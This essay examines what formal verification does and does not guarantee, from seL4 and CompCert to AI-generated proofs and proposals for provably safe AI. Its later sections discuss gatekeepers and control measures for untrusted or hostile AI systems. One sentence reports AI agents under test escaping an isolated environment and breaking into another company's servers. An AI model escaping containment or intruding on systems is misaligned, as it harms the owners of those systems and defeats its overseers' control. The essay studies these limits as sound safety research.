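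seL4's proof may have been good value. In *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, Heiser (2019) put seL4's cost at $400 a line, compared with $1,000 for a commercial kernel engineered to a high standard without such a proof. Heiser works on seL4, so the estimate is not neutral.

CompCert is a C compiler written mainly by Xavier Leroy. It comes with a proof that if a C program's behavior is well defined, the compiled program behaves the same way. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Leroy reported that the project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof. This guarantee depends on CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions being accurate, and on the separate programs that turn its output into machine code working properly.

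A small proved program can also protect a large unproved one. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes an autonomous Boeing helicopter that hired attackers gained enough control of in 2013 to crash it or send it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then divided the mission computer's software into compartments that seL4, the proved program, kept apart. In February 2017 the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot on board. The attackers were given full control of the camera's compartment from the start, but they could not get out of it to affect the flight.

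The prediction that nobody would ever prove a real system correct was wrong. The seL4 team has kept its proofs up to date for more than 15 years, although De Millo and colleagues had also doubted that a proof could be kept valid as the program changed. The seL4 proofs now exceed a million lines.

### What the proof of seL4 takes for granted

Nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the proved code of the seL4 kernel since 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. Over the same period, people found at least small defects in every kind of unproved code in the kernel. This is unusually good evidence because both kinds of code belong to the same project, though much of the unproved code deals directly with the hardware and may be harder to get right.

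The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. There could be errors in the Arm version's assembly code, which is about 340 lines, or in the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware might not work as the formal model predicts, and devices that write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel.

The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The Foundation knows this assumption is false. Programs share the processor's fast temporary storage, called a cache, so one program may learn something about another from how long its own memory accesses take. The model doesn't include this timing. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels the model includes.

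The proof also assumed that managing the cache has no effect on the kernel's behavior, and in July 2026 that assumption failed. Programs sometimes need the kernel to synchronize the cache with main memory. On some older Arm processors, a program with enough authority could request this for a piece of memory that no longer had a valid address. The kernel didn't check for an invalid address, so the processor raised a fault and the whole system crashed. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the defect as critical and says it affected all previous versions, including verified ones.

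Four months earlier, Heiser had written that the verification made kernel crashes impossible. The article mentions the assumptions elsewhere. Heiser's 2019 slides were more careful, listing kernel crashes among the things ruled out "as long as the assumptions are satisfied".

Other defects were in versions of seL4 that had no proof. One let a malicious program on some Intel-type processors run its own code inside the kernel. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another, which could crash the kernel on similar machines and was present from release 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. The Foundation's slides *sel4 verification*, from around the end of 2024, list 18 of 32 configurations as verified. A customer who hears that seL4 is proved correct therefore has to ask which configurations the proof covers, much as VIPER's customers should have asked which part of the chip was proved correct.

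The seL4 proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Parnas warned in 1985 that proofs about processes sharing memory were much harder, and more than 40 years later the seL4 team is still working on a version for several cores.

The seL4 proofs continue to expand. On June 29, 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a proof for a version of the kernel that guarantees processor time to critical tasks. Heiser had expected it in 2027. On August 21, the company completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Work on the proofs also uncovered some of the defects that the July release fixed.

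For its next release, the seL4 Foundation audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified versions of the kernel. In *seL4 News*, it thanked Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, for reporting several of the problems. The proofs make such an audit easier because auditors have to check about 1,500 lines and a list of hardware behaviors instead of the whole kernel.

### Two searches for bugs in verified software

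A project's own records contain only the bugs that somebody noticed. Two groups of outside researchers went looking for more.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program prints a number that depends on the final values of its variables. Csmith avoids the parts of C whose meaning the language standard leaves open, so each program has only one right answer. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed. If two numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

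That included CompCert, but only the parts its proof did not cover. One of its bugs concerned this comparison:

−1 <= (1 && x)

In C, 1 && x is 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise, so the comparison −1 <= (1 && x) should always be true. The program that CompCert produced evaluated it as false, because CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into a huge positive number. This mistake and five others like it were in the front end, which prepared the C program for the proved part of the compiler. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

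Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of a processor. One instruction stores a number in a 16-bit field, so the number can't be lower than −32,768, but the description omitted this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432 without violating its theorem. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so it never ran.

The researchers found no bugs in the proved middle part of the compiler, where the other compilers had many. In a passage that the seL4 Foundation quotes, they say this was "not for lack of trying", since they had spent about six years of processor time on the search.

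In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Such systems run on several computers and have to stay consistent when some of the computers fail. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. For instance, a server could lose data if it crashed while updating its saved state. Three bugs were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

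| Where the bugs were | CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or machine description | 2 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 2 |
| Unproved code and interfaces | 6 | 11 |

The CompCert column leaves out a few inputs that crashed the compiler. The numbers are small, and the three distributed systems were research prototypes whose developers cared mostly about the proofs. But the zeros in the top row are impressive, because distributed systems are notorious for subtle errors in the logic that keeps the computers consistent.

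Most of these failures have little to do with Smith's example of a warning system that mistook the moon for a missile attack. The connecting code could have been proved correct too, as could most of CompCert's front end. The bugs arose because people proved the most difficult part of a system and trusted the rest. Testing is good at finding such bugs, and Fonseca and colleagues' tests of the boundary between proved and unproved code detected 13 of the 16.

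The two bugs in the verification tools are similar in kind to the flaws in Lean's kernel. They are the only bugs in the table that could make someone believe in a proof that didn't exist. The five in the second row are closer to what Smith and Fetzer had in mind, since correct proofs relied on incorrect descriptions.

### A handshake that kept its secret

A system can be broken even when everything in its proof is right. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets the phone and the router each be sure who the other is. The proof covered a description of the messages, not any particular program.

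*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker within range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. The device encrypts its data with a stream of secret numbers computed from the key and a counter. Reinstalling the key resets the counter to its starting value, so the device uses the same secret numbers again.

A simplified version with single digits shows why that is dangerous. Suppose the device encrypts a digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. If the secret digit is 5, a 7 becomes 2. An eavesdropper who guesses that this part of the message was a 7 can work out the 5. This is harmless unless the device uses the 5 again. If the counter goes back and the device encrypts a 4 with the same 5, the eavesdropper sees a 9 and knows that it stands for 4.

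The attacker never learns the key, and the identities of both devices are still genuine. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack doesn't contradict the proof, because the handshake does have the properties that were proved. But people wanted their messages to be private, and that also depends on what the device does with the key afterwards. The proof's description of the handshake didn't cover when a device should install the key.

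As with the radar at Thule, engineers could fix the problem once they knew about it. They changed the software so that devices no longer reinstall a key that is already in use. In 2020, Cremers and colleagues published a formal analysis of Wi-Fi security that does cover the counter. But by 2017 the protocol had been in use for more than a decade, and the proof may have made people less inclined to look for flaws in that part of it.

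### Leveson's claim about requirements

Nancy Leveson, the expert witness in the Therac-25 cases, writes in a column quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". On this view, the software usually meets its specification, but the specification is unsafe. Leveson adds, much as Smith did, that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

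Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. In a 1993 paper, Lutz reported that the potentially dangerous errors most often arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. This supports Leveson's view of where to look, but the study covered errors caught in testing rather than accidents, and only two projects at one laboratory.

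Accidents are also hard to sort into requirements errors and programming errors. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, and one instruction converted a measure of sideways speed into a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they had calculated that the value would stay small enough on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up sideways speed much faster. The number overflowed and the guidance computer shut down, as its backup had already done for the same reason.

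A programmer might call this an overflow bug, but Leveson would presumably call it a requirements error, since the software did what Ariane 4 needed. A proof based on Ariane 4's flight path would have been valid but would not have saved Ariane 5. However, the proof would have needed a precondition limiting the sideways speed, which the Ariane 5 engineers could have compared with their own flight plan. Even the Therac-25 accidents don't fully fit the claim, because in 1990 Leveson blamed them on poor programming.

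The claim is about accidents and would be much less convincing about attacks. Intruders look for ordinary programming errors, such as code that writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. No specification includes that behavior, and seL4's proofs rule it out in the proved code. This probably explains why verification has been more successful in security than in preventing the kind of accidents Leveson studies.

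People who verify software don't seem to dispute these limits. Heiser writes that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because the expectations are informal. The Foundation's page on its assumptions says "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", which is almost exactly Fetzer's position. Klein told Muehlhauser that it may make little sense to verify a system if the world around it behaves so randomly that even the best possible program would be right only half the time. Critics made these arguments in 1985 and 1988, and the people with the most successful proof now use them to explain what their proof means.

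### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, the cost of writing proofs limited verification to a few small programs that many people would reuse. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. That is 900 times as long as the original proof of seL4.

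A typical program in the project had about 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines. That is 30 times as long as the hypothetical proof that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude and its collaborators turned each test into a statement about every possible input, and Claude then tried to prove it. When a proof failed, the cause was sometimes a real bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that could make a widely used library write past the end of its memory.

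The theorems are much weaker than those about seL4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. The theorems show that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that its output is correct, so a version of the summation program that returned 0 for every n would pass, as would a library that opened a compressed photograph and returned the wrong picture.

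A weak specification can still be the right choice. Nobody had to understand what each library was for, and attackers often exploit crashes and memory errors. But readers may take "formally verified" to mean that the library does what it is meant to do.

AI systems can write stronger specifications too, but it's less clear how often they get them right. In 2025, Ye and colleagues measured this with VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. They counted a specification as good only if it accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. The best AI system managed this on about half the tasks and proved its program correct on fewer than 5 percent. AI systems have become far better at proofs since then, as the 123 libraries show, so these success rates are certainly out of date. The systems have probably improved at specifications as well, but a specification is harder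 to score, because in ordinary programming somebody first has to work out what the right answers are. People had already done that for the VERINA tasks.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They describe an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalize some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short requests. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in saying customers still need experts, but the record of seL4, CompCert and the Wi-Fi handshake supports their argument.

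Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, follows RFC 1950, a public description of the zlib format from 1996. The proof establishes much more than that the program won't crash, and Claude didn't have to invent the specification, because engineers had used it for 30 years to write programs that exchange compressed data. Parnas thought that people could state requirements precisely only after they had built something similar, and compression is a good example. Most programs that companies write for their own use have no comparable specification.

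## Whether an AI system can be proved safe in the real world

Few programs have a specification as good as zlib's, but somebody wrote each instruction in an ordinary program for a reason. A neural network, the kind of program at the core of most current AI systems, instead gets its behavior from a large collection of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network gives good answers on many examples, and people usually can't tell what any one parameter is for. They can still prove things about a trained network, because running it is only a long series of arithmetic operations.

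### What people can prove about a neural network

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a tiny network with one input and two of these units:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose x is the reading of a pressure sensor, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a valve opens whenever f(x) is positive. Engineers want the valve to stay shut at normal pressures, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. They could test only some of these readings. Interval arithmetic covers them all at once, by working out the range of each intermediate result:

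- 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2.
- 1 − x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- f(x) is therefore at least 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and at most 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

f(x) is negative for every x from 0.4 to 0.6, so the valve stays shut. The result is far enough below 0 that a chip's rounding errors won't make it positive.

At x = 0.7, f(x) is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the valve opens. The proof doesn't establish that real readings stay between 0.4 and 0.6. It also doesn't establish that a reading of 0.5 means normal pressure, since the sensor may be stuck. In the four-variable model that Jackson describes, the proof covers the program but not the sensors or the environment.

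Interval arithmetic is fast, but it can overestimate the range of possible outputs because it treats each x in a formula as a separate variable. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between 0.4 and 0.6 interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Treating the two halves of the input range separately narrows this to −0.1 to 0.1, and smaller pieces narrow it further. But halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. Another method splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on or off, but 300 units can have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Modern tools avoid checking most of these cases, but no known method is fast for every network.

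In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property was that a network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Tools for such proofs then improved quickly, and by 2022 an annual competition for them included an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters. Some AI systems that write text have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many.

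The properties proved about image networks are also modest. A typical proof shows that small changes to some pixels of one particular picture won't change the network's answer. A proof that a network recognizes every picture of a pedestrian would be more useful, but it would require a formal definition of such a picture, and people train networks to recognize pedestrians because they can't write that definition.

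Sometimes researchers can replace the network with an ordinary program. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method extracted the algorithm from the network as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training examples. The proof applies to the extracted algorithm, so anyone who wants its guarantee would need to run the code instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It also helps that everyone agrees on what addition is, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for good medical advice.

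### Putting the environment inside the proof

David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, among them Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend proofs beyond the AI system to its effects. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
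- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

McCarthy's airport example had much the same structure, with a theory of pilots and airplanes as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also want quantitative guarantees, such as a proof that the chance of harm stays below some number.

A small version of Smith's drug system shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI system chooses a dose every hour. The world model is that the body removes half of the drug in it between one dose and the next. So if a patient has a milligrams just after one dose and the next dose is u, the new amount is

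a/2 + u.

The safety specification is that the amount of the drug in the patient's body never exceeds 10 milligrams. To enforce this, engineers add a gatekeeper, a short program that reduces any dose above 5 milligrams to 5. If the amount after one dose is at most 10 milligrams and half of it is left at the next dose, the new amount is at most 10/2 + 5 = 10 milligrams. The amount only falls between doses, so a patient who starts with no more than 10 milligrams never has more than 10.

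This is an invariant, like the one for the summation loop. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chooses its doses, so it holds even if the system has a trillion parameters or is trying to poison the patient. This makes the approach attractive for AI systems too large or too poorly understood to verify directly. Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's coauthors, recommends a more general arrangement in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of these proposals. An untrusted AI system would supply a design or an action together with a proof that it meets certain goals, and a trusted system would check the proof, with little computation, before anyone used the design.

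Tegmark and Omohundro had made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. They hoped for proofs about physical machines, such as drones that can't cause harm and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. They also imagined AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time. In the FAR.AI talk, Tegmark argues that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

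Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea in a program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* says the original plan, in early 2024, was to demonstrate that advanced AI could have an economic impact in areas where safety matters. The program changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI was advancing so fast that it made more sense to build a broader mathematical toolkit than to invest in specialized AI systems to use it. ARIA canceled the part of the program meant to develop a general-purpose workflow. Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and the program now applies its tools to cybersecurity.

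ARIA attributes the change to the progress of AI, not to doubts about world models. Still, those doubts are easier to avoid in cybersecurity, because much of the environment is other software, which people can describe exactly. However, attackers look for whatever the description leaves out, such as the cache timing that seL4's model omits.

### How a wrong world model limits the guarantee

The drug proof covers more of the environment than a proof about the program alone, but Smith's objection still applies. Somebody has to find out whether the patient's body removes half the drug every hour. If a patient with weak kidneys removes only a quarter, 10 milligrams falls to 7.5 after an hour, and the next full dose of 5 raises it to 12.5. Repeated doses take the amount toward 20, twice the limit, even though the proof contains no error.

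People in AI safety recognize the distinction. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries had discussed. It uses "verification" for the question "did I build the system right?" and "validation" for "did I build the right system?"

A simple bound shows how much the fit matters. Let e be the proved bound on the chance that harm occurs while the world model holds, and let d be the chance that the world model fails. Any harm occurs either while the model holds, which has a chance of at most e, or when it has failed. The chance of harm together with a failure can't be greater than the chance of the failure itself, which is d. Therefore

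chance of harm ≤ e + d.

The bound e + d doesn't assume that the two kinds of harm are independent. With e = 10⁻⁹ and d = 10⁻², it is 0.010000001, or slightly more than 1 percent. Making e a thousand times smaller would lower the bound only to 0.010000000001, while halving d would nearly halve it.

The proof can still be well worth having. Suppose the AI system, without the gatekeeper, would give 1 patient in 10 an overdose even when the world model was right. The bound would then be 0.1 + 0.01, or 11 percent, and the proof reduces it to about 1 percent. After that, a stronger proof would hardly lower the bound, so effort should go into checking whether the world model is right.

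Estimating d, the fraction of patients the world model doesn't fit, requires observation. Suppose doctors measure the drug in 300 randomly chosen patients, and the model fits all of them. If it failed for 1 percent of patients, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the doctors can be fairly confident that d is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that d is below one in a billion, they would need to measure about 3 billion patients. They would also have to assume that future patients resemble those they measured. No such calculation works for an enemy, who can change tactics after seeing the measurements.

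### How much of the environment people can model

Omohundro was answering a critique by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that nobody would soon obtain strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world, because no engineered system has such proofs today. Self-driving cars, for example, use AI, and lives depend on them. Companies have spent millions of dollars on making them safe, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

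Dickson's example of successful verification is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to establish that the onboard software had no internal flaws that would make it fail, but they had no proof that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

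Some proposed proofs would need far more ambitious world models. Dickson argued that researchers would have to simulate a new virus and a whole human body over several years to predict precisely how the virus would affect people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state. A team at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

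The specification can be equally hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, developers would have to define misinformation, which is hard because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. They would also have to predict who might read an answer and what those readers would do with it.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules. In the long argument that followed, one participant doubted that someone who knew only the fundamental laws, and had never seen water freeze, could predict how it freezes under pressure. This participant said engineers use different approximations for each problem and build in large margins to suppress the effects they can't model. Another replied that a computer of unlimited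 power could calculate water's freezing point from the known laws, and that engineers generally know what their approximations leave out.

Both could be right, because one was discussing the laws and the other was discussing what people can calculate from them. Neither kind of knowledge would have been enough at Thule, because the designers had not accounted for the moon.

Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but doubted that it would help much with modeling until it surpassed human experts. Omohundro reported in the same discussion that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorems was, if anything, too cautious, and the proofs about 123 software libraries are an early sign of those applications. AI systems can probably help build world models too, but even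 a very capable one needs measurements from patients to learn how fast their bodies remove a drug. Making proofs easier to produce makes it easier to keep e small but does much less to reduce d.

Dickson also raised a problem that Fetzer would have recognized. Even if a DNA synthesizer comes with a valid proof that it can't make anything dangerous, its owner still has to know that this machine is the one in the proof, with no altered circuits or hidden access. Someone using an online chatbot has even less chance of checking, because the AI system runs on a company's computers. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

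### Narrower guarantees

Some readers of Dickson's critique thought its targets were unfairly chosen. One objected that the narrower question of whether a customer is using a synthesizer to make something harmful can be checked without simulating a human body. For example, engineers could try to prove that a synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This claim is well suited to proof because it is about strings of letters. It doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, but biologists can read the list and add to it.

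In the same discussion, a skeptical participant agreed that programmers could prove that a piece of code never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. To prove something broader, such as that the code never sets off an unknown bug in some database elsewhere on the internet, they would have to describe every way the rest of the world might be vulnerable. Proving that a program is harmless to everything else is therefore much harder than proving that it resists attack.

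A more cautious world model can also make a guarantee more trustworthy. In the drug example, the engineers could assume only that the body removes at least a quarter of the drug between doses. The gatekeeper must then limit each dose to 2.5 milligrams, since 7.5 + 2.5 = 10. The proof now covers the patient with weak kidneys and everyone who removes the drug faster. But a patient who removes half of the drug between doses never builds up more than about 5 milligrams from these doses, which may be too little to work. A cautious model lowers d by restricting what the AI system may do, and a model cautious enough to cover every patient might rule out treatment altogether.

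Monitoring can help without being so restrictive. A nurse could measure the drug in the patient's blood before each dose and stop the treatment if the amount was higher than the world model predicts. If this prevented harm in 90 percent of the cases where the model fails, the bound would be e + 0.1d, which in the earlier example is about 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Monitoring requires an accurate measurement, enough time to act, and a safe way to stop. Hospitals usually meet the last condition because they can pause a treatment, but a missile defense has no such option during an attack.

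People can also leave the AI system unproved and verify the software around it. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI systems, by making sure that programs have no security holes and that hardware doesn't leak secrets. Verified hardware could also limit how much computing power an AI system can use. Boeing's helicopter showed that a small proved program can confine a large untrusted one. But another participant pointed out that a hostile AI system might build its own infrastructure somewhere else. Omohundro called this "potentially huge" and thought international agreements with provably private sensors might help.

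In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, the speaker broadly favors using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on making AI itself safe. A company selling only verified tools would have trouble competing with one selling a generally capable AI system. The speaker is more dismissive of proofs about biology, saying they would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is a guess made for effect, and the objection doesn't apply to verified software, on which the two sides mostly agree.

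### What a safety proof depends on

Even a narrow proof that a program is safe doesn't by itself make the deployed system safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four conditions under which it does. The symbols in the title come from logic. "No input ever makes this program break the rule" is a Π₁ claim, meaning that it covers every case, so a list of passed tests can't establish it. "This statement has a proof" is a Σ₁ claim, which a single proof is enough to establish.

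Their four conditions are:

- The proof checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. The Lean bugs show how this can fail.
- The mathematical theory behind the proofs must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
- The definitions must mean what people intend. A program may provably satisfy a formula for "no escape" that allows some kinds of escape.
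- The schema must fit the deployed system. The schema is the list of what each symbol stands for, such as which of a real machine's connections count as inputs.

For the second condition, the theory only needs to be consistent. Suppose it proves that a program is safe, but some input makes the program break the rule after 1,000 steps. Those steps can be written out as a proof, in the same theory, that the program breaks the rule. The theory would then prove both a statement and its opposite, which a consistent theory can't do. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But Kang and Kim point out that logicians have studied the assumption of consistency for a century and that every proof shares it, whereas each new program needs its own evidence of safety.

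The last two conditions correspond to the gaps that Smith described. His factoring program failed because the definition of a factor allowed 1 and 14. The radar at Thule failed because the deployed system could receive signals that its model did not include. Kang and Kim argue that the schema separates security from mathematics, since nobody deploys a theorem about prime numbers. In their view, even a valid proof about the modeled environment would not have prevented the incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into another company's servers.

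Checkers, theories and many definitions are reusable, so they can become more reliable as more people depend on them. But the schema has to be checked for each system, possibly while an adversary is testing it too. All four conditions add to the chance that a guarantee fails, but the schema probably adds the most for most systems that act on the physical world.

### Undecidability is a different limit

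Some recent work argues from a theorem of Turing's that nobody can fully verify AI systems. In 1936, Turing proved a result implying that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no procedure can judge the safety of every program either. Suppose a program runs another program, M, and does something forbidden if and only if M stops. The first program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that could judge the safety of every program could also tell whether any given program stops.

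*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and breaks a rule only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system and decides which may run. Watching a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action. But no finite set of rules, even with machine-checkable evidence, can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. Requirements to keep a secret or to answer every request are harder still, because the gatekeeper can't be sure of catching every violation of them either. With a time limit, the task is no longer impossible, but the gatekeeper would need nearly the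 whole limit to check some programs.

Pérez-Acle writes that these results concern the worst case and don't imply that actual AI systems fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the trouble came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to judge every program. It can accept only those that come with a proof, as long as they include everything it must allow. Kang and Kim similarly note that undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, the summation loop can be proved to stop, even though no method can decide whether every loop stops.

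A more capable AI system can't remove the limit. Kang and Kim prove that a system that proposes candidates and checks them will give up on infinitely many problems that have an answer, however good its proposals are. Better proposals can only help it find more of the answers within a given time. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a computer can reach, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

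The proof in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no theory can certify all the complex cases that comply with a policy. Hasan measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and proves that, beyond some level, no fixed theory can prove both that a case is complex and that it complies. That is correct, but only because the theory can't prove that the case is complex. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay at least 50 meters from the vehicle ahead. If the record of a traffic scene includes that distance, a checker can certify compliance with one comparison, however complex the rest of the scene is.

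Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even a simplified version of the problem of a system checking its own meaning is NP-complete. A computer can solve such a problem in principle, but it might take too long because nobody knows a generally fast method.

Smith's argument doesn't depend on undecidability, which limits what people can prove about a program and a specification inside a model. Smith was asking whether the model fits the world. A machine that could answer every mathematical question about the Thule radar's program would still have had no information about the moon unless somebody had supplied it. Nothing about the valve network is undecidable, because a few lines of arithmetic settle the question for normal pressures, but a stuck sensor can still make it fail.

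### Smith on responsibility and judgment

An AI system might be able to handle situations that a proof can't cover because its model leaves them out, as a responsible person does. Smith did not rule this out in 1985, but nobody knew what responsibility consists of, so engineers had no explicit model of it to build into a machine.

Training has partly overcome that difficulty. Nobody can write down how to recognize a pedestrian either, but networks learn to do it from examples. Current AI systems also have much of the common sense that programs lacked in 1985. They can read Smith's refrigerator contract and point out that a cold plastic bag would satisfy it. This weakens his claim that designers can't rely on a computer to interpret incomplete instructions, although it doesn't show how often the computer will interpret them correctly.

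Smith returned to the subject in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He used "reckoning" to mean calculation in a broad sense, including what neural networks do, and "judgment" to mean careful thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and fits the situation. He credited neural networks with handling messy detail that older programs had to leave out. But he argued that a system with judgment must also care about the difference between its representations and the world, and hold itself answerable to the world when they disagree. He thought the AI systems of 2019 were very good at reckoning and had no judgment. He worried that people would rely on them where judgment was necessary, and would come to expect only reckoning of each other.

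AI systems have become much better at reckoning since then. Kang and Kim report that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had produced more than 700 manuscripts of mathematical proofs. That isn't good evidence of judgment in Smith's sense, because a proof checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one without caring about either. Present systems also often notice that an instruction makes no sense or that their own answer was wrong, which looks like part of what Smith wanted. But Smith would presumably ask whether they do so because they care about getting the world right, which is hard to establish from behavior alone.

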